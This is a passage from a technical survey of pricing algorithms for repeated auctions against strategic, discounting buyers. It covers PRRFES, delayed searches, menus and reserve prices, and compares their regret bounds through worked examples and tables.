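v − p < γ^r / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^r)) · (d + γ·u),

where d is the furthest that later prices could fall below p, and u is the next price increase after an acceptance. The right-hand side shrinks quickly as r grows. With a large r, the buyer lies only about prices barely below their value, and such lies cost the seller little.

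The seller's total loss is at most

(v·r + 1)·K + T·(1 + γ)·γ^r / (2(1 − γ)(1 − γ^r)),

where K is the largest possible number of search phases, which is 6 for a million rounds. The first term, mostly the cost of refused prices, grows with r. The second is the cost of the lies that remain, and it shrinks. With γ = 0.99 and r = 1,200, the two add up to at most about 7,800, whatever the buyer's value.

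If the seller knows an upper limit on γ and chooses r accordingly, the loss is of order T_γ·log T·log log T. Ignoring the log log T factor, which hardly grows, this is within a factor of log T of the lower bound. In simulations, the algorithm also lost far less than Monotone when Mohri and Muñoz Medina set r to log T without using γ. But each simulated buyer could only imitate a buyer with a lower value, chosen from a list of values 0.03 apart.

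### When the seller doesn't know how long the game will last

Monotone and the search with penalties both need to know T, the number of rounds, in advance. Drutsa points out that an ad exchange usually doesn't know how many rounds an advertiser will stay for, and he found that this rules out many natural algorithms.

Consistent algorithms, such as binary search, never go below a price the buyer has accepted or above one the buyer has refused. If the seller doesn't know the number of rounds, T, no consistent algorithm is no-regret against a strategic buyer, although the rule seems sensible when the buyer's value never changes. Repeating refused prices a fixed number of times doesn't fix this.

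Drutsa traced the problem to algorithms that can lower their price twice in succession. Suppose the seller opens at 0.5, drops to 0.4 after 18 refusals and drops again after another 18. The buyer has a value of 0.501 and γ = 0.9. If they accept the opening price, all later prices are at least 0.5, so their total surplus is at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If they refuse both prices throughout, no later price exceeds 0.4. In a long game, this is worth at least

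0.101 × 10 × 0.9^36 ≈ 0.023.

The buyer therefore refuses the opening price, after which the seller can never charge more than 0.5. The seller loses at least 0.001 in every round, so its total loss grows in proportion to T.

More repeats would deter this buyer but not one with a value even closer to 0.5. Since the seller must fix r without knowing T, there is always some value at which the buyer profits from lying. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's algorithm avoids this by using more repeats in longer games, so that the seller loses less and less per round to the remaining lies. Drutsa's result holds however the buyer discounts.

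His solution, an algorithm called PRRFES, appeared in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers* (2017). It never goes below an accepted price, but it may later go above a refused one:

- In phase l = 0, 1, 2, …, the seller raises the price from the last accepted price in steps of 1/2^(2^l), so the steps are 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/16.
- When the buyer refuses a price, the seller repeats it until the buyer has refused it r times.
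- The seller then charges the last accepted price for 2^(2^l) rounds, whatever the buyer answers.
- The next phase starts from the same accepted price with smaller steps, and can climb past the price the buyer refused.

A false refusal gains little under this rule. It can lower the price by one step at most, and the price may later rise again anyway. Drutsa shows that the buyer refuses a price p falsely only if v − p is less than

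γ^r / (1 − γ − γ^r)

times the size of the step. If γ^r is at most (1 − γ)/2, this factor is at most 1, so the buyer's value is never more than one step above the refused price. With γ = 0.99, this takes 528 repeats. The seller's loss is then at most

(r·v + 4)·(log₂ log₂ T + 2).

That is about 3,400 over a million rounds and 3,900 over a trillion. For any fixed γ below 1, the loss is of order log log T, which is also the best possible order against a truthful buyer. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* extends this guarantee to auctions with several bidders.

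A fixed number of repeats may not be enough if the buyer discounts in some other way, even when T_γ is small. Drutsa's example gives round t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)). These weights add up to less than 1 however long the game lasts, so T_γ is small. But later rounds gradually gain weight relative to the current one. By round 100, PRRFES's deterrence condition requires more than 10,000 repeats, and the number keeps rising.

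### A rule that never lowers its price

Drutsa also asked whether a seller who doesn't know T could avoid raising a price after lowering it, since this might confuse buyers. He proposed a variant of PRRFES that never lowers its price. The price starts at 0 and rises when the buyer accepts it. A buyer who wants it to stop rising refuses it r times. The seller then offers the same price again for a number of rounds in which the buyer's answers don't affect later prices, and the buyer accepts.

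A strategic buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts 0 and then sees a price of 1/2. Accepting it immediately would raise the price to 1 permanently, so they refuse r times and then buy at 1/2 for a while. In later phases the price rises towards 0.8 in smaller steps. A truthful buyer would accept 1/2 immediately and never buy again, because the price would stay at 1. The algorithm therefore has linear regret against truthful buyers, although its loss against suitably patient strategic buyers is of order log log T.

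Here the penalty must be long enough to stop the buyer from halting the price too early, but short enough that halting it is still worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, Drutsa's conditions allow between 390 and 458 repeats. The seller also needs to know γ quite precisely, since a penalty of 420 repeats meets the conditions only if γ is between about 0.9893 and 0.9905. If γ is at most 1/2, no penalty works, because the current round matters to the buyer at least as much as all later rounds combined.

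In the published version of *Weakly Consistent Optimal Pricing Algorithms in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyer*, Drutsa (2018) calls never lowering the price "nearly necessary" for such an algorithm to be no-regret.

### Which algorithm loses least?

The table compares the algorithms for a buyer with a fixed value over a million rounds. The figures for Monotone are approximate losses for the worst value, calculated from the buyer's best response. The figures for the search with penalties and PRRFES are proven upper bounds, so the actual losses may be smaller. The last row is T_γ/e, the lower bound from earlier.

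| Algorithm | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, without knowing γ | 91,000 | 500,000 | 909,000 |
| Monotone, adjusted to γ | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Search with penalties | 7,800 | 78,000 | 781,000 |
| PRRFES | 3,400 | 48,000 | 626,000 |
| Minimum for any algorithm | 37 | 368 | 3,679 |

PRRFES has the best guarantee for γ = 0.99, but Monotone does better against more patient buyers if the seller knows γ. Against these buyers, the penalties are so long that a few refusals take up much of the game. PRRFES has the best guarantee again if the game is long enough. With γ = 0.999 and 100 million rounds, its loss is at most about 51,000, compared with 106,000 for the search with penalties and 316,000 for the adjusted Monotone.

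### When the value changes every round

Amin and colleagues designed the Phased algorithm for buyers who draw a new value each round. The algorithm chooses from a finite list of prices, and phase i lasts 2^i rounds. The seller first explores by offering every price equally often, in a fixed order. For the rest of the phase, it charges whichever price brought in the most revenue during exploration.

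The buyer lies only during exploration, since later answers don't affect prices. These lies cost something immediately and pay off only once exploration is over. Suppose each lie costs the buyer at least 0.1, and the buyer tells n of them. They are cheapest in the last n rounds of exploration. Even if the lies then earned the buyer 1 in every later round, they could pay only if

0.1·(γ^(−n) − 1) < 1, which means γ^(−n) < 11.

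With γ = 0.99, the buyer can't profit from more than 238 such lies in a phase, however long the exploration lasts. In a long exploration, the lies are therefore a small share of the buyer's responses. The buyer may still lie about prices very close to their value, where a lie loses them little. Amin and colleagues handle this by assuming that demand doesn't jump between nearby prices, so these lies barely change the estimates.

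The length of the exploration depends on a parameter α between 0 and 1. For a given list of prices, the loss is at most of order T^α + T_γ^(1/α), ignoring logarithmic factors. More exploration increases the first term and reduces the second. If T_γ = T^c, the best choice is α = √c, which gives an upper bound of order T^√c. With T_γ = T^(1/4), for example, the upper bound is of order √T, while the lower bound is of order T^(1/4).

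*Revenue Optimization against Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2015) adapts UCB, the bandit algorithm that a patient buyer could hold at a price of 0.1. The adapted version adds an extra bonus to each price's score, large enough to offset a given number of lies, so the seller keeps returning to prices that seem to sell badly until the lies no longer matter. It uses information from every round, unlike algorithms that learn only during separate exploration phases.

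This works only if the buyer lies a limited number of times. Mohri and Muñoz Medina argue that a buyer with changing values can't realistically work out the best strategy, because the number of situations to consider grows like T raised to the number of prices. They assume instead that the buyer answers truthfully whenever lying could gain at most a small amount ε. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, such a buyer stops lying after at most 917 rounds, but with γ = 0.999 this limit rises to about 11,500.

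With a finite list of prices, the seller's loss is of order log T plus a term roughly proportional to T_γ. If the seller can charge any price between 0 and 1 and the revenue curve has a single rounded peak, the loss is of order √T + T^(1/4)·T_γ, apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed γ, these rates are essentially the same as those a seller can achieve against truthful buyers.

### Using what the seller can see

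The seller often knows some features of each item, such as the web page and the visitor for an ad slot. *Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2014) assumes the buyer's value is a weighted sum of such features, with weights only the buyer knows. Its algorithm, LEAP, offers random prices between 0 and 1 for about T^(2/3) rounds. A truthful buyer who values an item at 0.7 accepts a random price 70% of the time, so an answer counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no equals the value on average. The seller uses these answers to estimate the weights. For the rest of the game, it charges slightly less than the estimated value of each item.

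Random prices also make lying expensive, since few of them fall close to the buyer's value. Nedelec and colleagues give a short version of the argument, in which the number of profitable lies is at most

2·log(8n)/log(1/γ),

where n is the number of learning rounds. In a game of a million rounds, LEAP learns for 10,000 of them. The limit is about 210 lies if γ = 0.9 and about 2,250 if γ = 0.99. If γ = 0.999, it is more than 22,000, so the argument no longer rules out a lie in every learning round. Apart from logarithmic factors, LEAP's loss is of order T^(2/3)·√T_γ.

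### What happens as the buyer becomes more patient?

The next table shows how each guarantee depends on T and T_γ, leaving out constants. The last four rows also leave out logarithmic factors. The seller can't lose more than T in total, so a guarantee above T adds no information.

| Algorithm | Buyer's value | Loss grows at most like | Guarantee is empty once T_γ reaches about |
|---|---|---|---|
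| Monotone, without knowing γ | Fixed | T_γ·√T | √T |
| Monotone, adjusted to γ | Fixed | √(T_γ·T) | T |
| Search with penalties | Fixed | T_γ·log T·log log T | T/(log T·log log T) |
| PRRFES | Fixed | T_γ·log T_γ·log log T | T/(log T·log log T) |
| Phased | New each round | T^α + T_γ^(1/α) | T^α |
| Modified UCB, finite list of prices | New each round | T_γ | T |
| Modified UCB, any price | New each round | √T + T^(1/4)·T_γ | T^(3/4) |
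| LEAP | Depends on visible features | T^(2/3)·√T_γ | T^(2/3) |

As γ approaches 1 in a game of fixed length, T_γ approaches T and every guarantee in the table becomes empty. In a game of a million rounds, Monotone's original guarantee is already empty when T_γ reaches about 1,000, and LEAP's is empty when T_γ reaches about 10,000. In both cases T_γ is at most 1% of T, and the impossibility theorem shows only that a loss of order T_γ is unavoidable.

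### Are advertisers really impatient?

Amin and colleagues cite retargeting and campaigns tied to a launch as evidence that advertisers are impatient. An advertiser retargeting a particular visitor doesn't want to wait, because the slot loses value with delay. But it can refuse today's slot and bid for a new visitor next month, and it may care about next month's prices almost as much as today's. Retargeting therefore doesn't show that advertisers care little about later purchases.

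In a film campaign, later slots are worth less to the advertiser, so the seller can't earn much from them either. The benchmark T·v still counts every slot at full value. The chance that an advertiser leaves the exchange, which Vanunts and Drutsa treat as a form of discounting, also reduces both sides' future gains. If both sides expect the same chance of departure, they are equally patient, and the seller can't profit from penalties.

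The algorithms work only if the buyer discounts faster than the seller, as an advertiser might if it is short of cash or its managers have to meet quarterly targets. Even then, the discount between two rounds may be tiny. If an advertiser discounts by 1% a day and faces 10,000 auctions a day, its effective horizon is about a million rounds. To deter the false refusal in the first example of this section, the seller would have to repeat the price for about 178 days. This doesn't depend on the number of auctions per day, because more auctions also mean less discounting between them. The penalty in PRRFES would last almost four years.

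If the advertiser instead halved the weight of its gains every day, the simple penalty would take less than three days and the PRRFES penalty about 15. Discounting this steeply might suit a short campaign, but few advertisers with a continuing business are likely to do it.

Nedelec and colleagues call the difference in patience "artificial", since the intermediaries that bid for most advertisers can plan as far ahead as the seller. Mohri and Muñoz Medina also cite such intermediaries, but as a reason to expect values to change from round to round. Both points can be true, because an intermediary's value for a slot may change with every visitor and client, while the intermediary itself stays in the market after any single campaign ends.

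The seller still needs the buyer to be impatient, even if the buyer's perfect strategy is hard to work out. Under Mohri and Muñoz Medina's definition, a buyer who could gain more than ε by lying still does so, and the number of rounds in which this is possible grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A profitable lie can also be simple, since against ordinary UCB the buyer only has to refuse every price above 0.1.

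## Do delayed reactions or menus do better than single prices?

The algorithms in the previous section deter false refusals by repeating the refused price. If the refusal was honest, the seller may then sell nothing for hundreds of rounds. Two newer methods avoid most of these lost sales. In one, the seller waits before acting on an answer and charges a safe price in the meantime. In the other, the seller offers two quantities instead of one price, so a buyer who turns down the larger quantity still buys the smaller. Both work well against an impatient buyer, but neither helps against a buyer as patient as the seller.

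### Waiting before using an answer

The first method comes from Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*. They study a wide class of games in which one side commits to a policy and the other reacts, with pricing as one example. Suppose the seller ignores every answer for D rounds. An answer in round t can then change prices only from round t + D onwards. Seen from round t, everything the buyer could gain in those later rounds is worth at most

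γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

A lie that costs the buyer more than this can't pay. To rule out every lie that costs more than ε, the seller needs a delay of

D = T_γ·ln(T_γ/ε),

rounded up, where T_γ is 1/(1 − γ), its value in a game that never ends.

| Buyer's discount factor | Delay for ε = 0.1 | Delay for ε = 0.01 | Delay for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47 | 70 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 691 | 922 | 1,152 |
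| 0.999 | 9,211 | 11,513 | 13,816 |

Greater accuracy adds little to the delay, but greater patience adds a lot.

A buyer who refuses a price p below their value v loses v − p, and one who accepts a price above it loses p − v. With this delay, the buyer therefore answers falsely only if the price is within ε of their value, so every answer is one that a truthful buyer with a slightly different value would give. The seller then only needs an algorithm for truthful buyers that tolerates slightly wrong answers. *Learning to Lead* (2025) uses the same argument for an agent who reports private information to a principal. There, a delay of ℓ rounds limits the future gain from a false report to 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ), where B bounds the payoff in one round.

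### A search that tolerates small lies

Ordinary binary search can't cope with such answers. If a buyer with a value of 0.505 refuses 0.5, the search never looks above 0.5 again. The seller then loses at least 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues add a margin for error:

- The seller keeps an interval that contains the value, at first from 0 to 1, and offers its midpoint. The tolerated error ε is a quarter of the interval's width.
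- If the buyer accepts, the new interval starts ε below the midpoint. If the buyer refuses, it ends ε above the midpoint. Either way, the new interval is three quarters as wide as the old one.
- Before offering the next midpoint, the seller charges a safe price for T_γ·ln(T_γ/ε) rounds, whatever the buyer answers. This price is 0 at first and later lies slightly below the bottom of the interval the seller had before the latest answer.

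Suppose γ = 0.99 and v = 0.8. Refusing the first midpoint, 0.5, would cost the buyer 0.3, more than the tolerated 0.25, so the buyer accepts and the interval becomes 0.25 to 1. After 600 rounds at the safe price, the seller offers 0.625. Refusing that would cost 0.175, less than the tolerated 0.1875, so the buyer might lie. But the interval would then be 0.25 to 0.8125, which still contains 0.8.

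Each midpoint can cost the seller a whole sale, and the search needs about 49 of them in a million rounds. While waiting, the seller loses at most 4/3 of the interval's width per round. The waits get longer, but the intervals shrink much faster, so the waiting losses add up to order T_γ·log T_γ. The total loss is of order

log T + T_γ·log T_γ.

This is better than the T_γ·log T_γ·log log T bound of Drutsa's PRRFES once T_γ is at least of order log T. With γ = 0.99, the losses add up to at most about 3,500 over a million rounds and 3,600 over a trillion, compared with 3,400 and 3,900 for PRRFES. For a fixed γ, log T eventually outgrows log log T and PRRFES becomes better again, but with γ = 0.99 this takes about 2^1300 rounds.

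Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, consider a different kind of error, where up to C of the answers can be completely wrong and the rest are exactly right. Their binary search repeatedly checks both ends of its interval and backtracks if the answers contradict each other. The loss is of order C + log T if the seller knows C, and C + log² T if it doesn't. They cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can guarantee C + log log T, so no algorithm that tolerates such errors can match the fastest search for truthful buyers with only an extra loss of order C. Their algorithm doesn't solve the problem of a fully patient buyer. The seller must still lose an amount of order T against such a buyer, so the buyer must be willing to lie in a substantial share of all rounds.

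### Delays, batches and an unknown discount factor

Any learning algorithm can work with a delay if the seller runs D copies of it in turn. Each copy sets the price once every D rounds and sees only the answers to its own prices. But every copy has to learn the same thing from scratch, so the loss can be up to D times as large.

Batching usually loses less. The seller fixes its prices for B rounds at a time and uses the answers only when a batch is complete. But an answer in the last round of a batch can still change the price in the next round. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by running two copies of the algorithm on alternate batches. While one copy sets the prices, the seller waits at least B rounds before using the answers to the other copy's prices, and the loss at most doubles. The pricing search doesn't need the second copy, because the only answer that matters comes at the start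 of each wait.

They also apply delay to buyers who draw a new value each round. The seller tries about T^(1/4) prices in turn and drops any that clearly earn less than another. Because of the delay, it drops bad prices a little late, but it keeps trying the remaining prices in the meantime. If the revenue curve has a single rounded peak, the loss is of order √T + T_γ, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the guarantee for the adapted UCB from the previous section multiplies T_γ by T^(1/4).

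The seller needs to know γ to choose the delay. If it doesn't know γ, it can run several searches side by side with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Searches with short delays may end up with the wrong interval, so the seller relies on those with longer delays and uses the others only as far as they agree with them. For a fixed value, the loss is then of order log T·(log T + T_γ), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors.

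### Why waiting doesn't work on a fully patient buyer

If γ = 1, a gain in a thousand rounds is worth as much to the buyer as a gain now, so delaying the seller's reaction doesn't make lying less attractive. Suppose the seller uses the delayed search with waits designed for γ = 0.99 in a game of a million rounds. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who doesn't discount can refuse every midpoint, which keeps the bottom of the interval and the safe price at 0. The search ends after about 63,000 rounds, and the seller gives the good away from then on. The buyer passes up gains of about 37 but gets the good for free in every other round, so the seller earns nothing.

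Longer waits would only spread the 49 midpoints over more of the game. This buyer loses 0.3 by refusing 0.5, so refusing is profitable whenever it can save them more than 0.3 in all later rounds combined. To deter it, the seller would have to wait until the game was almost over, when hardly any sales would be left to price. The impossibility theorem implies that no delay can work, because a seller that waits still uses a rule to set prices from past answers.

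### Offering a smaller quantity

The second method replaces the single price with a menu of quantities, each with its own payment. If a quantity is the probability of getting the good, the buyer pays whether or not they get it.

Zuo first considers a truthful buyer and a menu that offers every quantity a at a price of a²/2. A buyer with value v gets a surplus of v·a − a²/2, which is largest at a = v, so the seller learns the value after one round from the quantity bought. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.8 buys 0.8 units for 0.32. The seller loses at most 1/2 in that round and can charge v from then on. A patient strategic buyer would instead choose a tiny quantity to get a tiny price for the rest of the game.

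*Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (2023) had already used menus to learn an agent's private information. It left open how well a menu with few options would work and how to maximise the principal's payoff during learning. Zuo's algorithm for a discounting buyer addresses both questions for pricing with a menu of only two options.

The seller keeps an interval from a to a + δ that contains the value. Its midpoint is m = a + δ/2. The seller offers the buyer a choice between

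- a quantity of 1 − δ for a payment of (1 − δ)·a, and
- a quantity of 1 for a payment of a + δ²/2.

The buyer's extra surplus from the larger quantity is

(v − a − δ²/2) − (1 − δ)(v − a) = δ·(v − m).

A truthful buyer therefore takes the larger quantity if their value is above the midpoint and the smaller one if it is below. At the start, a = 0 and δ = 1, so the smaller option is nothing at all and the menu is simply a posted price of 1/2. If the buyer accepts, the next interval is 0.375 to 1. The midpoint is then 0.6875, and a buyer with a value of 0.8 faces this choice:

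| Quantity | Payment | Buyer's surplus | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.659 |
| 1 | 0.570 | 0.230 | 0.230 |

The larger quantity is better for the buyer by 0.070, which is 0.625 × 0.1125.

The seller loses at most 2δ whichever option the buyer takes. The smaller quantity brings in (1 − δ)·a, which is at most δ less than a, and the buyer's value is at most δ more than a. As the interval shrinks, the smaller quantity approaches a full unit and the loss from either option approaches zero. With a posted price, the seller loses v each time the buyer refuses, however narrow the interval.

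### How the menu deters lies

The seller repeats the same menu for a fixed number of rounds, called a phase. The buyer's first choice determines the next interval, and the buyer must repeat it until the phase ends. If they switch, the seller sells them nothing for the rest of the game. Without this penalty, the buyer could lie once and take the better option for the rest of the phase. The seller never has to carry out the threat, because switching is never in the buyer's interest.

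A false choice therefore costs the buyer something in every round of the phase. If the value is at least δ/8 away from the midpoint, the cost per round is at least δ·δ/8. Over a phase of D rounds, this adds up to at least

(δ²/8)·(1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ).

The later gain is at most γ^D/(1 − γ), since the buyer can't gain more than 1 in any round. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears on both sides and cancels, so lying doesn't pay if

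D ≥ ln(1 + 8/δ²)/ln(1/γ).

For the interval from 0.375 to 1 and γ = 0.99, this takes 306 rounds. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who chose the smaller quantity throughout would lose about 6.7 and could gain at most 3.7 later.

Under delay alone, the buyer loses from a lie in only one round, so the delay must be long enough for that loss to outweigh any gains in all later rounds. The delay therefore contains a factor of log T_γ. The menu's phases don't need this factor because the loss from lying also accumulates over roughly T_γ rounds.

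Buyers whose values are within δ/8 of the midpoint may still lie, so the two possible next intervals overlap. If the buyer chooses the larger quantity, the next interval runs from m − δ/8 to the old upper end. If the buyer chooses the smaller quantity, it runs from the old lower end to m + δ/8. In the example, the intervals are 0.609 to 1 and 0.375 to 0.766. Both contain 0.7, so a buyer with that value stays in the interval whichever option they choose. Each new interval is 5/8 as wide as the last.

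After k phases, the width is (5/8)^k, so the loss per round is at most 2·(5/8)^k. The phases get longer, but only in proportion to T_γ·(1 + k). The total loss is therefore at most a constant times

T_γ·Σ (1 + k)·(5/8)^k, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum is about 7.1 however many phases there are, so the loss is of order T_γ and doesn't depend on T. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

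### How much does the menu save?

The table compares proven limits on the loss over a million rounds. The figures for the delayed search and the menu are the sums of the limits for each phase.

| Method | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRRFES | 3,400 | 48,000 | 626,000 |
| Delayed binary search | 3,500 | 46,000 | 576,000 |
| Two-item menu | 1,500 | 15,200 | 152,000 |
| Minimum for any method | 37 | 368 | 3,679 |

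The menu's figures hold for any number of rounds, whereas the loss with posted prices must grow at least like log log T. But log₂ log₂ T is only 4.3 for a million rounds and 5.3 for a trillion, so removing this growth saves little in practice. Most of the difference in the table comes from shorter phases and from selling part of a unit where a posted price would sell nothing.

A second option also helps if each buyer comes only once and answers truthfully. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (Dai, Lin and Slivkins, 2026) studies customers whose values all come from the same unknown distribution. Suppose the seller wants to know how many of them have values between 0.50 and 0.51. With posted prices, it has to estimate the sales rate at each of these two prices and subtract. Random error in the estimates can hide a small difference. With two options, the seller can design a menu on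 which only customers in this range choose the smaller quantity, and count them. This reduces the worst-case loss from order T^(2/3) to order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Seeing every customer's exact value would not improve on the √T rate.

The menu's advantage disappears as the buyer's patience approaches the seller's. The first phase lasts about 2.2·T_γ rounds in a long game, so with a million rounds it lasts the entire game once γ is above about 0.999998. At γ = 1 the first phase never ends, and because its menu is a posted price of 1/2, the seller charges 1/2 in every round and can lose up to T/2.

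### What if the seller simply asks?

Economists often study direct mechanisms, in which the seller asks for the buyer's value at the start. For each value the buyer might report, the seller has already committed to a quantity and a payment for every round. The buyer can report any value and leave at any time, so the seller must choose quantities and payments under which no buyer gains by reporting a false value, leaving early, or both.

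Zuo proved that direct mechanisms, which ask the buyer to report their private information, are exactly as powerful as adaptive menus. The revelation principle, which earlier reduced the repeated game to a single sale, also converts any adaptive menus into a direct mechanism.

The other direction is harder, because a direct mechanism can charge two buyers different prices for the same quantity in the same round. A menu can't do this, since both buyers would choose the lower price. Zuo's solution, price equalisation, charges both buyers the lower price and adds the difference to the next payment of the buyer who would have paid more. The seller multiplies the postponed amount by γ_t/γ_(t+1), so that it costs the buyer as much as before. Repeating this round by round turns the lists into a tree of menus.

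Suppose there are two rounds, the buyer's discount factor is 0.8 and the value is either 0.4 or 0.8. The seller asks for the value and applies these terms:

| Reported value | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | One unit for 0.40 | Nothing |
| 0.8 | One unit for 0.48 | One unit for 0.70 |

Both buyers do best by telling the truth. The buyer with a value of 0.8 gets a surplus of 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.40, the same as from reporting 0.4. To replace the question with menus, the seller charges both buyers 0.40 in round 1 and postpones the other 0.08 of the high-value buyer's payment. The seller divides this 0.08 by the discount factor and adds the resulting 0.10 to that buyer's round 2 price, which becomes 0.80. The buyer's surplus is still 0.40, and the seller now collects 1.20 instead of 1.18 from that buyer.

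The seller no longer needs to ask the buyer anything. It posts a price of 0.40 and then 0.80, and only a buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts the second (the proof assumes that an indifferent buyer does what is best for the seller). Postponing payments is safe because the original terms already gave the buyer a reason to stay. Without that reason, the buyer could have reported whichever value had the lower first payment and left after one round.

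The same conversion shows that posted prices are as powerful as direct mechanisms that sell only whole units. Menus can therefore beat posted prices only by selling partial quantities, and asking the buyer to report their value gives the seller no further gain. Zuo leaves open whether the equivalence holds with several buyers, or with a buyer whose preferences can't be described by a single number.

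The two approaches have the same smallest possible regret, so the lower bound of order T_γ applies to both. In the hundred-round game with possible values of 0.4 and 0.8 and no discounting, the seller could ask the buyer's value and promise 50 units at 0.4 each if the answer is 0.4, or 100 units at 0.6 each if it is 0.8. The buyer answers truthfully, so the seller knows the value before the first sale, but it still loses 20 whichever value the buyer has, as it did with the fifty-round test.

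## Do many buyers, short-lived buyers or buyers that learn make the problem easier?

Every method so far sets a buyer's later prices from that buyer's own answers, which gives a patient buyer a reason to lie that no delay, penalty or menu removes. That reason weakens or disappears if the answers affect only other buyers' prices, if no single answer affects any price by much, or if the buyer leaves before prices can change. It also disappears if the buyer picks bids by trial and error, without considering how the seller will respond.

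### Prices that depend on other buyers

Suppose a company sells monthly access to a database to a thousand customers, and sets each customer's price based on which past offers the other 999 accepted or refused. A customer who refuses a price below their value loses a month's access and can lower only other people's prices. However patient customers are, they therefore do best by accepting prices below their value and refusing prices above it. If all the values come from one distribution, the company learns that distribution over time and can charge everyone close to the Myerson price.

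This avoids the earlier objection that past bids are a poor guide to values because buyers shade them. The seller still can't charge each buyer their own value, because buyers would shade their bids again if those bids affected their own prices.

Auctions are harder because the bidders compete for the same item. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2020) studies second-price auctions with the same bidders in every round. The bidders draw new values each round from one distribution, which the seller doesn't know. They care only about their average gain per round, so they don't discount future gains.

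Suppose there are two bidders with values evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the seller sets a common reserve price from both bidders' past bids. If both are truthful, the reserve settles at 1/2 and the seller earns 0.417 per round, compared with 0.333 without a reserve. But one bidder can bid about 0.38 whenever their value is between 0.38 and 0.67. The reserve then falls to 0.38, and this bidder's average gain rises from 0.083 to 0.109. The seller's revenue drops to 0.383, losing about 40% of what the reserve had added.

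Small lies are especially tempting to bidders. A bidder who misreports only values within a small distance d of the reserve loses at most about d each time, and she misreports in a share of rounds proportional to d. Her average loss per round is therefore of order d², while the reserve falls by an amount of order d.

Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's remedy is to set each bidder's reserve price at the level that would have earned the most from the other bidders' past bids. The highest bidder wins the item if their bid meets their own reserve, and pays the greater of that reserve and the second-highest bid. If the highest bid falls short, the item stays unsold, even if another bidder has met their own reserve.

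Leaving the item unsold when the highest bidder misses their reserve prevents another kind of manipulation. Suppose the seller instead removed everyone who missed their reserve and sold to the highest remaining bidder. In the two-bidder example, one bidder could bid 1 whenever their value was above 1/2. This would push the other bidder's reserve up to 1 and shut them out. The dishonest bidder could then buy at 1/2 without competition, for an average gain of 1/8 per round instead of 1/12. If only the highest bidder can win, shutting out a rival gains a bidder nothing, because the items the rival would have won go unsold.

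The mechanism is periodic ex-post incentive compatible, meaning that after any history of bids, each bidder does best by bidding truthfully, provided the others bid truthfully from then on. If the others don't, truthful bidding may not be best. A bidder whose value is below their reserve is indifferent between bidding truthfully and making any other bid below the reserve. The seller can break such ties by occasionally dropping all reserves to zero without warning.

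The benchmark for revenue is a second-price auction with the Myerson price as its reserve. Under a standard condition on the distribution of values, no other single-round auction earns more on average. If the seller sets reserves using data from the last W rounds, its revenue is within a fraction ε of this benchmark once W is of order log(1/ε)/ε². If it uses all past rounds, its total loss over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For exponentially distributed values, the loss is at least about T^(1/3).

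Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning*, describe Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's guarantee as linear regret, and cite Amin and colleagues' theorem to show that patient buyers allow nothing better. The description is correct for a seller who uses a fixed window W of past rounds and so loses the same small share in every round, but a seller who uses all past rounds loses less and less per round. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns a single buyer, so the seller can't learn about that buyer from other bids. The theorem still applies if the bidders' values are fixed and the benchmark is the highest of them, because when all bidders but one have a value of zero, the seller effectively faces a single buyer.

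### When the other buyers are a poor guide

Personal reserves need at least two fairly similar bidders. If one tends to have higher values than the other, the seller sets the higher reserve for the wrong bidder, because each reserve reflects the other bidder's values. Small differences reduce revenue only slightly, since a price close to the best one earns almost as much. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh prove that the loss grows with the square of the difference. In their example, one bidder's values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the other's are higher by a constant. The seller loses 0.54% of its revenue if the constant is 0.1 and 3.9% if it is 0.3.

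Large differences between bidders, however, can greatly reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose one bidder's values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 0.1. The first bidder's reserve is then 0.05, and the second's is 0.5, which the second bidder can never meet. The seller earns about 0.058 per round, but could have earned 0.25 by ignoring the second bidder and charging the first one 0.5.

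The bidders also have to act independently. For example, an intermediary that bids for both advertisers in an auction can lower each one's reserve by shading the other's bids.

If the seller can charge entrance fees, it can earn even more than the Myerson auction. With two bidders and evenly spread values, each bidder gains 1/6 per round on average from an auction without a reserve. The seller can charge each of them almost 1/6 before they learn their value for that round. The fees and the auction together bring in almost 2/3, the average of the higher value. In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's design, the seller estimates each bidder's fee from the other bidders' bids in an opening phase. Bidders can still gain a little by lying, but this gain shrinks as the opening phase gets longer. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh acknowledge that current advertising markets don't readily accommodate such fees.

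### Hiding each bid in noise

Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, let a bidder's own bids affect their later prices, but only slightly. In their basic model, one bidder arrives each day and the same bidder may return on up to τ days. Values can differ between bidders and between days, and need not come from any distribution. The method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's data:

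- The seller uses a grid of prices α apart. For each price it keeps a running total of what that price would have earned from past bids, with random noise added.
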